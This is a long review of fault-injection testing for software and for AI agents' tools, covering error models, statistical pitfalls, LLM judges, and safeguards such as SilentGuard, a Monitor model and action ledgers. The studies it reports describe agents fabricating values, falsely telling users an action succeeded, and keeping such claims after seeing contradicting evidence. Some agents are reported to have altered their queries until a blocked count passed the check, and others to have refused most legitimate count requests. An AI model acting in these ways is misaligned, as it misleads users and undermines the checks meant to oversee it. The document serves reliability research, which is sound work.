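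Limiting how often the worst failures occur may work better than giving them more weight in a score. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an airline can't make up for missing that target by being punctual. They similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score for agents, because an average could hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a separate barrier to deployment.

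Testers should publish the count for each grade, whatever weights they use. A single score can hide large differences even when no failure is disastrous. *ToolFailBench* tested 19 models and found that some with similar totals failed in quite different ways. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 89 percentage points on tasks that should be answered without a tool.

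Buyers have to choose one agent, and separate counts make agents harder to rank than a single score does. Koopman and colleagues suggested comparing systems at the most severe grade where failures still occur, then moving down the scale as vendors eliminate the worst failures. For agents, this would mean comparing lasting damage first and silent failures next. A buyer who prefers a weighted score can calculate one from the published counts, but can't recover the counts from someone else's score.

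## What a fault-injection result does and does not prove

A buyer can rank agents by published counts, but the ranking may depend on which faults the tester chose. Johansson, Suri and Murphy, in *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, found this problem with an operating system. They corrupted the arguments of calls between Windows CE and three of its drivers (the programs that control hardware), and repeated the experiment for each of three kinds of bad value. A bit flip changes one binary digit of the original value. A data-type error, as in Ballista, substitutes a value chosen for the parameter's type, such as 0 or the largest integer. Fuzzing substitutes a random value.

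For each driver, the researchers estimated how likely an error in each function was to crash or hang the whole system. They then added up the estimates, with a higher total indicating a more dangerous driver.

| Kind of bad value | Serial port driver | Network driver | Storage card driver | Injections | Running time | Functions that could bring down the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.86 | 5,742 | 76 hours | 17 |
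| Data-type error | 1.50 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 946 | 10 hours | 9 |
| Fuzzing | 1.56 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 3,495 | 40 hours | 7 |

Of the three drivers, the storage card driver looked the most dangerous under bit flips and the safest under the other two methods. Bit flips also exposed many more vulnerable functions. Johansson and colleagues suggest that a random value from fuzzing is usually so far from the correct one that a simple check catches it. Flipping one of the last bits of a memory address gives a nearby address, which may pass the check and do damage later. Fuzzing still found one vulnerable function that the other two methods missed.

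The ranking of agents can depend on which fault a benchmark injects. In the ToolMaze results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat MiniMax-M2.7 after a single error message but fell behind it after a single wrong result.

### How bugs look from the outside

One way to choose better faults is to find out what bugs do to a component's output. In *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014) put 2,957 bugs, one at a time, into three widely used C libraries for parsing XML, compressing files and managing databases. The bugs were of kinds that earlier studies had found in released software, such as a missing function call or a missing check. The researchers recorded everything each library wrote to memory that the calling program could read, and compared it with what the library wrote without the bug.

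Bugs in these libraries corrupted much more data than most fault injectors do. Older tools often corrupted a single bit or byte, but when a library bug corrupted shared data, the median was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library. In 75.2% of the cases where a library returned a wrong value, it had also corrupted data in memory. For example, a function that reads from disk might return both the wrong byte count and the wrong data. LFI, the injector that returns false error codes from libraries, reproduces only the wrong return value.

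Natella, Winter and colleagues examined the wrong values themselves in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, a larger study of ten programs and more than 10,000 bugs. Most wrong integers were either special values such as 0 or close to the correct number. Bit flips were rare. Corrupted lists and similar structures usually either lost elements or contained wrong ones, but seldom both. When a bug affected the interface, it corrupted data without any error signal in 45.8% of cases and with one in another 16.0%.

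By this standard, some handwritten agent faults are more realistic than others. MCP-Injector's random words look little like the output of a buggy library. Kaynar and colleagues' truncated tables and Kraishan's dropped list items are much closer. However, Kraishan's changed numbers are off by 20% to 60%, and an agent may find smaller errors harder to notice. The agent tests described earlier also tend to return either an error message or bad data, so they provide little evidence about how agents handle replies that contain both.

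The comparison is only a rough guide, because a calendar server that replies in text may fail differently from a C library. The "actual" errors in Lanzaro and colleagues' title came from bugs that the researchers inserted because they could not find enough documented ones. According to *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in cloud software, how representative a fault is depends on its location, its context and the conditions that trigger it, as well as its value.

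Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on agent tools. The 221 verified fixes to MCP servers that Taraghi and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, because a tester could undo each fix and record what the broken server returns.

Unrealistic faults are still useful for finding weaknesses. If an agent responds to one by inventing a revenue total, its developer has something to fix. But the faults must be realistic when someone uses the results to predict how often an agent will fail in service, or to choose between two agents.

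### Faults that never reach the agent

Three studies counted the runs in which the planned fault never fired, and they treated those runs differently:

| Study | Runs that should have had a fault | Runs in which no fault fired | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 1,536 | 226 (14.7%) | Left out |
| Kaynar and colleagues | 2,100 | 118 (5.6%) | Kept |
| Iannillo and colleagues | 450 | 55 (12.2%) | Kept, with a second figure that leaves them out |

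(Kraishan's full total is 1,920 trials, but 384 of them were fault-free by design.)

Including runs in which no fault occurred can change the headline result. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, the 395 runs with at least one fault averaged 2.72 out of 10 for task completion, compared with 8.15 for the matching fault-free runs. The other 55 runs had no faults and averaged 6.93, compared with 7.61 for their matching runs. The average score was therefore 60% lower across all 450 runs and 67% lower across the 395 with faults.

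Both figures are correct. The 60% drop covers all runs in which agents were exposed to this set of faults, including runs where the agent avoided them, while the 67% drop covers only runs in which a fault occurred. The 55 runs are not a fair control group for the 395, because more than half of the 55 made no tool call and the group scored lower even without faults.

Leaving out runs where the fault never fired can introduce its own bias, because the agent's behaviour determines which runs remain. In Kraishan's study, 99% of the timeouts fired but only 71% of the missing-tool faults did, because those required the agent to call one particular tool. In the 273 trials where the agent tried to use the missing tool, 39.9% ended in the same state as a fault-free run. If the other 111 trials had matched at the ordinary fault-free rate of 63.3%, the figure for all 384 would be about 47%, and the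 harm would look roughly a third smaller.

Faults that fire but change nothing cause a similar problem. Of the 324 runs that Kaynar and colleagues planned with partial data, 84 had such a fault and 17 had no fault, so only 223 agents received damaged data. The reported fabrication rate of 38.3% corresponds to 124 of the 324 runs. If all 124 fabrications came from the 223 agents with damaged data, their rate was about 56%. The true rate probably lies between 38.3% and 56%, so the published percentage likely understates how often truncated data misleads an agent.

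Johansson and colleagues could avoid most of this problem by first running their test programs without injected errors, then deleting every planned injection into functions the programs hadn't called. This typically removed at least half of the test cases. The method works less well on agents, which don't always make the same calls. Kraishan took the target tools from each task's reference solution, and more than a quarter of the missing-tool faults still never fired.

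Even with that precaution, 51% to 75% of Johansson and colleagues' injections had no visible effect, depending on the driver and the kind of error. The system may have handled the bad value correctly, never used it, or stored it where it could cause a failure after the test ended. A test that ends without a failure can't distinguish these cases, so it is weak evidence of robustness.

### When two fault-free runs disagree

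Ballista's results were so repeatable that Kropp and colleagues could treat almost any change in them as real. Agents are much less consistent. Only 63.3% of Kraishan's repeated fault-free runs ended in the same state, and the rate ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for three other models.

Two runs can end in different states that are both acceptable. One might name the calendar event "Auditors" and another "Meeting with auditors", and a program that compares every field would count them as different. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a fault-free run. About 37% of runs would have differed even without a timeout, so the 40% that didn't match can't all be counted as runs that timeouts ruined.

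Of Kraishan's four faults, only the missing tool had an effect larger than this ordinary variation. That doesn't prove the other three harmless, because a small effect is easy to miss with so much background variation. When Kraishan also adjusted for differences between models, the renamed parameter appeared to reduce recovery too.

A paired design removes some of the noise. Each faulty run has a fault-free partner with the same task, model and harness, and the tester analyzes the difference between their scores. If *X* is the fault-free score and *Y* the faulty score, the variance of the difference is

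Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

A hard task tends to lower both scores, so their covariance is positive and the difference between them varies less. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points and their correlation is 0.5, the difference also has a standard deviation of 3 points. It would be about 4.2 points if the tester had matched runs at random.

Comparing runs with their fault-free partners also helps separate the effect of faults from weaknesses a model already had. Iannillo and colleagues' larger model finished fewer runs than the smaller one under faults (91.1% against 95.6%), but it also finished fewer without them (96.9% against 99.1%). Faults lowered the larger model's completion rate by 5.8 points and the smaller model's by 3.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between those drops runs from −3.0 to 7.5 points, so the experiment can't show which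 model tolerates faults better.

Reusing the same tasks across trials also makes a result less certain. Kraishan analyzed 374 trials with wrong values, but they came from only 24 tasks. If one task makes a wrong value easy to spot, every model that attempts it will tend to do well, so the trials are not independent. Kraishan therefore estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials. Agents treated the wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 45.7% to 71.2%. Treating the trials as independent would have given roughly 54% to 64%. The interval from resampling tasks is about two and a half times as wide, which means the 374 trials contain about as much information as 57 independent ones.

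A tester with a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones. Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs come from 30 tasks, so small differences in their results are less certain than they would be if each run used a different task.

### How far to trust the judge

Many agent studies use a language model to grade the runs, and a common check is whether two judges give the same grade. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 90% of runs are failures, two judges who each label 90% of runs as failures at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

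κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kaynar and colleagues had two Claude models sort the same 216 runs into behaviour categories such as retry loop, drift from the goal and fabrication. The models agreed on 67% of the runs, compared with about 21% expected by chance. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.58. When the same models compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure, they agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.91.

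High agreement shows that the judges are consistent, but they could still make the same mistakes. This risk is greater when the judges are similar, and both judges here come from Anthropic, as does the model that graded the published results. Having a correct answer to compare against reduces this risk.

There is no known correct answer for whether an agent noticed a fault, so a judge has to label each trial. Kraishan compared the judge's labels with one person's and got a kappa of only 0.47 for three categories (no reaction, acknowledged, or noticed but explained away). Merging the last two raised it to 0.69, but the two still disagreed on about one trial in seven. Errors of that size are unlikely to explain the 32-point gap in detection between explicit faults and wrong values, but they are a good reason to distrust a gap of a few points, such as the 4 points between DeepSeek's reasoning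 and non-reasoning models.

The scoring instructions can also lead to high scores for the wrong behavior. Iannillo and colleagues had a judge score each finished run five times and took the median, which reduces random error but can't correct a flaw in the instructions. One agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. When the researchers gave credit only to runs with at least a minimal score for appropriate tool use, the measured damage from faults to task fulfillment rose from 58% to 63%.

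### Did the agent see the evidence in time?

Even when a grade is correct, the explanation drawn from it can be wrong. If an agent repeats a false tool result, it may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. *SSCBench*, from October 2026, separates the two cases by recording when contradicting information reached the agent.

In the blocked flight change described earlier, the tool reports success although the reservation is unchanged. The two versions of the run differ only in the order of their last two steps:

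| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the false success message | Receives the false success message |
| 2 | Tells the user that the flight has changed | Reads the reservation, which has not changed |
| 3 | Reads the reservation, which has not changed | Tells the user that the flight has changed |

Both agents adopted the fault, meaning they treated the false information as true. The first agent responded before checking the record, while the second read the correct record and then contradicted it. An ordinary test would record these as identical failures, but only the second run is evidence that an agent disregards a correct record.

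The researchers built 120 test cases on simulated shop and airline services. They accepted a case only after showing that an agent could find the contradiction in time with its normal tools. They then ran five models on the cases and recorded whether each agent found the contradiction in time.

The blocked flight change produced 141 analyzable runs, and agents adopted the fault in 101 of them. In 57 of those 101, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. In the other 44, 17 agents saw it before they first relied on the false message and 27 saw it only afterwards. So 84 of the 101 runs should not be described as cases of ignoring the evidence.

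GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault in only one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it in 30 runs and adopted the fault every time. DeepSeek's score is clearly worse, but the experiment doesn't show what it would have done after seeing the unchanged reservation.

Whether agents looked for evidence of the fault also depended on the interface. In a separate comparison, the researchers removed a cue that led agents to read the reservation back. The number of runs in which agents got the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which they adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115. A small change to a tool can therefore make the same model look much more or less robust.

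Agents often used faulty data even when they had enough evidence to spot the fault in time. In another fault, the injector moved a return flight to an earlier date that conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply. The agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

The result also depends on when the test checks the agent's claims. By the end of the run, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late had stopped claiming that the flight was changed. Of the 17 that saw it in time and made the claim anyway, 14 still stood by it. A test that checks only the last message would miss most of the late group's mistakes, although a user may already have acted on the original claim.

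It is difficult to measure automatically whether and when an agent adopts a fault. A language model judge given a description of each fault found 83% of the runs that adopted one, but it identified the exact step where the agent first relied on the false information in only 49%. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 20 agents that had met a fault without relying on it, apparently because it responded to the fault itself. Three human reviewers agreed almost perfectly on which agents had adopted a fault (a kappa of 0.97). A study that makes claims about timing still needs people to read a sample of its runs.

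## Checks, wrappers and recovery records at the tool interface

Once a tester has recorded how a tool or an agent fails, someone can repair it and inject the same faults again. The second run shows whether the repair worked and sometimes that it broke something else.

### Wrappers that reject bad arguments

The Ballista researchers planned to follow their tests with repairs. Dizard describes how Ballista probes a module with exceptional inputs, then generates a wrapper, a layer of code around the module that filters out dangerous inputs. This suited buyers of commercial software because it did not require the source code. Kropp and colleagues pointed out that repeatable tests help the wrapper's author by isolating the exact calls that cause trouble. Pan and colleagues combined testing and hardening for CORBA's object request brokers.

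Fetzer and Xiao's *An Automated Approach to Increasing the Robustness of C Libraries* (2002) describes HEALERS, a system that automates most of the work of building wrappers for C libraries. HEALERS reads each function's parameter types from the library's header files and manual pages. These types are often too broad. For instance, a string parameter accepts any memory address, including NULL. HEALERS therefore generates a fault injector for each function to find a narrower "robust" type that the function can handle safely. It then builds a wrapper that checks every argument against the robust type before calling the function. The process needs little manual work, so it is easy to repeat for new versions of the library.

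Fetzer and Xiao tested the wrapped library with Ballista and found that the wrapper could prevent crashes, hangs and abnormal terminations. Since Ballista doesn't detect Silent failures, the result doesn't show whether the wrapped functions still accepted bad arguments and produced wrong answers.

Programmers sometimes leave out such checks to save time, but DeVale and Koopman (2002) made three systems at least five times more robust while slowing them by less than 5% in nearly every case, and usually by less than 2%. According to Fox's *Notes from E-commerce Dependability Workshop at DSN 2002*, their method validated inputs on entry to a function and saved the results so that the program did not have to repeat the checks.

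DeVale and Koopman suspected another obstacle, that developers don't know how fragile their software is. They asked three professional teams to estimate the robustness of their own code. Two teams' estimates were somewhat accurate, and the third team's were further from the measurements.

The speed of a check matters even less for an agent's tools, because a network request and a model's response take far longer than checking an argument. The closest equivalent to a classic wrapper is a check that Dip and colleagues built into the harness. It compares each request with the service's published list of parameters and rejects any request that contains an unknown parameter. In their test of nine public databases with a misnamed filter, the check reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% of runs and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%. The rejection came early enough for the agent to find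 the right name and try again.

The check needs a correct list to compare against. In this experiment only the agent's documentation was wrong, but if the service's published list had contained the same mistake, the check would have accepted the bad name. The check also misses filters inside a search string and bad values for valid parameters, such as the iNaturalist dates.

### Testing a count with two more queries

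An argument check can't help when the request is valid but the service returns the wrong result. Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, published in November 2026, mainly for this problem. The harness sends extra queries to the same service and tests whether the replies are consistent.

Suppose a catalogue holds 400 tissue samples, 120 of them from livers, and an agent requests the number of liver samples collected since 2020. The correct answer is 45. The harness also requests the number of liver samples *not* collected since 2020 and the number of liver samples overall. Every liver sample belongs to exactly one of the two date groups, so the first two counts must add up to the third:

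N(liver and recent) + N(liver and not recent) = N(liver)

45 + 75 = 120

The next table shows what happens when the service misbehaves. It assumes that half of the 400 samples are recent.

| What the service does | Liver and recent | Liver and not recent | Liver | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | Passes |
| Ignores the date filter | 120 | 120 | 120 | Fails, 240 ≠ 120 |
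| Joins the filters with "or" | 275 | 245 | 120 | Fails, 520 ≠ 120 |
| Ignores the word "not" | 45 | 45 | 120 | Fails, 90 ≠ 120 |
| Counts 2019 as recent | 60 | 60 | 120 | Passes |

This test covers only the last filter. If the service ignored the liver filter instead, it would return 200 recent samples, 200 older ones and 400 overall, and the sum would still be correct. The harness therefore repeats the test for each filter. For the liver filter, it would get 400 liver samples, 400 from other organs and 400 overall, so the check would fail.

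The last two rows of the table show the method's weaknesses. A service that ignores "not" can fail the check even though its original answer of 45 was right, while one that consistently applies the wrong rule passes with a wrong answer. Missing data or a database that changes between queries can also cause a false alarm. For example, a sample with no recorded date may appear in neither date group. The identity held on all 25 queries that Dip and colleagues tried on live services, but that is a small test.

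When a result fails the check, the harness repeats the call once in case the fault was brief. If the result fails again, the harness removes the number from the reply and tells the agent that the value could not be verified. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. If the agent keeps submitting any other count, the harness rejects it twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined.

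SilentGuard also uses less certain rules that it learns from normal replies, such as that a certain field is always positive. It estimates the chance of a false alarm as 1/(n + 2), where *n* is the number of normal replies that fitted the rule. It withholds a value only if this chance is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 such replies. No learned rule in the experiments had that many, so when a value broke one, SilentGuard warned the agent but did not withhold the value.

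### Why a warning was not enough

Dip and colleagues tested SilentGuard on tasks that asked how many records in a simulated catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a total, and each fault persisted, so the models could not detect the error by reading the records or repeating the query. Without protection, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs. When the harness ran the count check and warned the model about a failed result, they still gave a wrong count in 70.1%. When the harness withheld the failed result instead, the rate fell to 1.7%.

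The warning did affect the models' responses. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers after a warning mentioned it. They still gave the number, perhaps because the task asked for one. Adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, though the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 59%.

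| Model | No protection | Warning | Warning and permission to give no number | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Without protection, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to give a wrong count, but warnings helped it the most. A developer who tested only Sol might have concluded that a warning was enough, then switched to the cheaper Luna, for which the warning provided almost no protection. Warnings also reduced the three GPT-5.6 models' accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%, while their accuracy with SilentGuard was 98.1%.

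Another experiment separated the effect of the additional counts from the effect of blocking. A language model judged each result, either with or without seeing the counts. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or an instruction that the harness enforced. These are the shares of runs that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Verdict is advice | Harness enforces verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge doesn't see the additional counts | 71.7% | 70.8% |
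| Judge sees the additional counts | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Neither measure did much by itself. A judge that saw only a plausible number had no reason to reject it, and when a judge did have good reason to reject a number, agents mostly ignored it. The wording of the block matters less than whether the agent can still see the number. One version of SilentGuard rejected the failed count but left it in the conversation, and some models kept changing their query until one passed the check. Their wrong-answer rates ranged from 0.5% to 24.8%.

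### Withholding a number or repairing it

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving no answer. Under these faults, it reduced the share of runs with a correct answer from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of runs ended without the requested count.

SilentGuard's net effect depends on how often faults occur. Dip and colleagues combined their faulted and fault-free results to estimate what would happen if a quarter of tasks had a fault. Out of 100 tasks, an unprotected agent would give about 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 non-answers. With SilentGuard, it would give about 65 correct answers, 2 wrong ones and 33 non-answers. For almost any user, avoiding 20 wrong answers is worth losing 3 correct ones.

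These figures overstate SilentGuard's performance because the count check could detect all six kinds of fault in the main experiment. After finishing the design, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model. They also tested an automatic repair method, which calculated the count a different way when the check failed.

| Protection | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
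|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 79 | 102 | 35 |

SilentGuard still gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as no protection, but it also lost about half of the correct ones. Its 53 wrong answers all came from faults that passed the check. Automatic repair did much worse on the new faults than on those it was designed for, where it found the correct count in 57.3% of runs. It got slightly fewer counts right than no protection. The effect depended on the kind of fault. Repair raised the number of correct counts from 27 of 36 to all 36 for one kind, but lowered it from 16 of 36 to 2 for another. Across the six faults, automatic repair marked 49 wrong counts as verified, and a user could not have distinguished them from the correct ones.

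That result is a reason for caution about Babu and Agrawal's much better figures. Their recovery system classifies each failure, chooses a matching response, and checks the outcome. For example, it might wait and retry after a timeout, correct a malformed argument, or fetch outdated information again. On their 100 tasks it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for simply retrying and 93.8% for making a new plan from scratch. The gap was wider when each method had only one recovery attempt (94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2%). This supports matching the response to the fault, at least where the system has a suitable response. But the system uses a predefined list of failure types, and the tools in the main benchmark behaved predictably, so the results don't show how it would handle a fault outside the list.

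Anyone who tests a repair should therefore keep some kinds of fault out of its development, as Dip and colleagues did. Rerunning only the original faults can confirm that the repair handles them, but a repair that fails on every other kind of fault would also pass.

Exact checks are also not always available. Dip and colleagues examined 84 documented operations in 13 public services and found that 61 allowed one. For searches that return a list, a different check tests whether every record fits the filter. In their tests, this check reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5% but also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%, a much worse trade-off than for counts.

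### Prompts, monitors and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, telling them to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. The models treated wrong values as a problem in 60.6% of trials without the line and 59.6% with it.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) had found in *Tools Fail* that a short warning did help models detect silent errors. Kraishan suggests that the task explains the difference. The models in *Tools Fail* judged a single output when asked to, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the error while working through a longer plan. Dip and colleagues later tried a checklist prompt based on the 2024 work. It reduced wrong counts, which contain no sign of error that a checklist could catch, only from 74.0% to 72.3%.

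Telling an agent how to check can be more effective, but it may make the agent too cautious. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves, the rate of wrong answers fell to just 4.5%. The rate of correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to give a count in most cases.

Instructing an agent to be honest helps when the agent knows that something failed. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% of runs to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The improvement was largest for faults with a visible error, such as denied permission, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because the agents did not know any data was missing.

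Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor adds a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which follows the agent's work after an error appears and can send it up to five corrections. Before the agent submits a final answer, the Monitor also runs up to four checks:

- Does at least one of the main values in the answer appear in a tool's output?
- If the answer contains no value that code can check, can the agent restate it with one?
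- If the answer is a sum, average or count, does recalculating it from the retrieved rows give the same number?
- Does the answer address the user's question and not a different one?

Ordinary code handles the first three checks, and the language model handles only the last. In an early version, a model judged directly whether the answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so it was barely better than chance at telling them apart. A rejection in the final version also does less harm, because the agent can revise its answer once.

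The Monitor raised the share of correct runs from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Unlike SilentGuard, it helped agents recover. Most of the gain in correct answers came from the two Llama models, which rose from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. The Monitor's model was stronger than any of the agents, so part of the improvement may come from better advice. The Monitor also needed many extra model calls, averaging 6.4 for a run in which the agent itself took 11 steps.

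With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because no error triggered it. The final check couldn't help much either. If an agent receives only half of a revenue table and adds it up correctly, recalculating the sum confirms the wrong total. A separate request for the number of rows might have exposed the gap, unless the fault affected that request too.

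Injected faults can also be used to train agents. PALADIN (Vuddanti and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on examples of tool use that contain deliberately inserted execution errors. Kraishan reports that trained agents recovered 89.86% of the time, compared with 23.75% for untrained ones. However, execution errors are visible, and learning to respond to them doesn't give an agent a way to find hidden errors. When Dip and colleagues trained a small model to decline unreliable results, it also declined them under new kinds of fault, but only when the harness showed it the outcome of the consistency check.

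Most of these results are consistent with each other if detecting a fault and acting on it are separate problems. Prompts and training can change how an agent acts once it has evidence of a fault. When a tool returns a well-formed but wrong result, that evidence usually has to come from another source, such as another query.

### When the confirmation is lost

Repeating a query to check its answer is safe because it changes nothing, but repeating an action may not be. In one of Dip and colleagues' comparisons, the harness sent every call twice and used the second reply. On tasks with brief silent faults, this had a success rate of 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard, but it also repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run.

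The same danger arises without a deliberate repeat whenever a reply goes missing, since retrying may act twice and not retrying may leave the action undone. Xu tested how well several safeguards deal with this, using a program that carries out an agent's actions on a simulated ticket system. Suppose an agent asks for a change to a support ticket. In the full version, the program takes these steps:

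1. It gives the action an identifier and records in a ledger on disk that the action is in progress.
2. It sends the request with a key that it computes from the identifier and the contents of the request.
3. The ticket system makes the change and stores the key. If another request arrives with the same key, it does not make the change again.
4. The program saves evidence of the result and marks the action as complete in the ledger.

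If the program crashes between the third and fourth steps, the ticket has changed but the ledger still shows the action as in progress. After restarting, the program checks with the ticket system whether the change happened, a step called reconciliation. If it did, the program marks the action as complete. If it did not, the program treats the action as not yet done. If the check is inconclusive, the action stays unresolved.

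Xu interrupted the program at chosen points, then removed one safeguard at a time and repeated the test. The ticket system's own log of changes, which was separate from the ledger, served as the oracle. The requests came from 96 recorded language model responses, which Xu replayed in every version. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and 7,513 on Linux, and the counts matched in the main comparisons.

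The full version repeated none of 200 actions after a crash or a duplicate request. Each of three simpler versions, which had neither a ledger of actions nor keys, repeated 117 of the 200. Removing individual safeguards from the full version showed what each contributes:

| Outcome | Full version | Without the ledger | Without reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | None | 0 of 300 | 0 of 200 |
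| Crashes after an action that left its outcome ambiguous | None | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Completed actions with no final ledger entry | None | 170 of 170 | 100 of 100 |

The last column shows the main finding. Without reconciliation, the program never repeated an action, but after each of the 100 crashes it could not determine whether the action had happened. Keys prevent a second change to the ticket but do not show whether the first was made.

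The 170 missing entries in the middle column are expected, because a program without a ledger can't make ledger entries. Recovery is a better measure of what the ledger adds. The full version reached the correct final state in all 300 applicable trials, compared with 200 without the ledger. Xu removed several related functions together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

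A second experiment tested lost and delayed replies directly. The simpler versions repeated actions in 66 of 100 trials and the full version in none. The simpler versions always added alerts and updated tickets twice, but they never moved a case from one status to another twice, because the system accepted the change only if the case still had its old status. A service can therefore protect some actions with a simple condition and no keys. Some duplicates also do more harm than others. Updating a ticket twice with the same text leaves the same ticket, while a second alert may send someone to investigate a problem that a colleague has already solved.

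### What the records cost

The full version completed about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. The rate fell from 319 to 42 on Linux and from 21 to 3 on Windows, where the program wrote to an external USB drive. The full version also used about 10 kilobytes more storage per action.

This slowdown may not matter for a single agent. The typical delay on Windows rose by about a tenth of a second, much less than a model usually takes to write its next call. The slowest cases are more noticeable, since the 95th-percentile delay rose by 1.3 seconds. The lower throughput would matter to an operator who runs thousands of agents at once, but they could limit the ledger to actions that change something.

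The safeguards also add a new way to fail. When Xu made the program fail to save its evidence, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, because the program would not mark an action as complete without that evidence. Xu considers this a policy choice that designers should make openly. Stopping is sensible for a payment, but it may be excessive for a calendar entry that anyone can check.

How well this would work elsewhere depends on the service. A key does nothing if the service ignores it, and reconciliation needs some way to look up what happened. Xu built both the program and the ticket system, and the thousands of trials reused only 24 cases. The trials therefore show that the mechanism can work, but give little evidence of how often it would help with real services.

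Replaying recorded requests also does not expose a problem that live agents would have. A replayed request has the same contents every time, so a key computed from those contents stays the same. But agents usually change the arguments when they retry, as Kraishan's did. If an agent asks for an event called "Auditors", loses the reply, and then asks for one called "Meeting with auditors", the two requests will have different keys. The service will treat the second request as new and book the hour twice, unless the harness recognises that both calls belong to the same action.

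A tester can check for this by letting `create_event` reach the server, discarding the reply and returning a timeout to the agent. When the agent has finished, the tester counts the events in the calendar and compares the number with what the agent told the user. The agent passes if there is one event and its message to the user is accurate. The test should also include runs in which the request never reaches the server, because otherwise an agent that assumed success after every timeout would also pass.

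## Agent failures that interface fault injection misses

The tests described so far depend on something going wrong at the interface, either a bad argument sent to a tool or a bad result returned by one. Agents also fail when neither happens. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models on ToolMaze with every tool working, and the best completed 77% of the tasks and the weakest 41.5%. Zhou and colleagues gave 21 models 199 short tasks with clear requests and working tools, and the models made the right call in 52% to 78% of them.

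Studies that compare each faulty run with a fault-free one tend to miss these failures, because any mistake the agent makes in both runs cancels out. A small difference between the two runs therefore doesn't mean the agent is reliable.

### Answers without a tool call

An agent that never calls a tool can't receive a fault from it. Iannillo and colleagues counted finished runs in which the judge gave at least 4 points out of 10 for fulfilling the task but fewer than 2 for using appropriate tools. These were plausible answers without evidence from a tool. Each condition had 450 runs:

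| Condition | Answers without tool evidence |
|---|---|
| No proxy | 16 (3.6%) |
| Proxy with faults switched off | 21 (4.7%) |
| Proxy with faults switched on | 27 (6.0%) |

Most of these answers therefore had little to do with the faults. With the proxy in place, LangChain produced 14 such answers and the MCP-Bench planner produced 4, whether faults were on or off. Only the OpenAI harness's count changed, from 3 to 9, which could be chance.

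*ToolFailBench* measures how often agents skip a necessary tool call and how often they ignore the result. In 750 of its tasks, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that conflicts with what the model probably remembers. The 19 models failed to make the necessary call in 12% to 29% of these tasks. For 17 of them, this failure was more common than ignoring the returned value, which they did in fewer than 6% of tasks.

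This design resembles silent fault injection, but the scoring is reversed. An agent fails in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* if it believes the tool over its own correct knowledge, but fails in *ToolFailBench* if it doesn't believe the tool. Training an agent to do well on only one of these tests could easily make it worse at the other.

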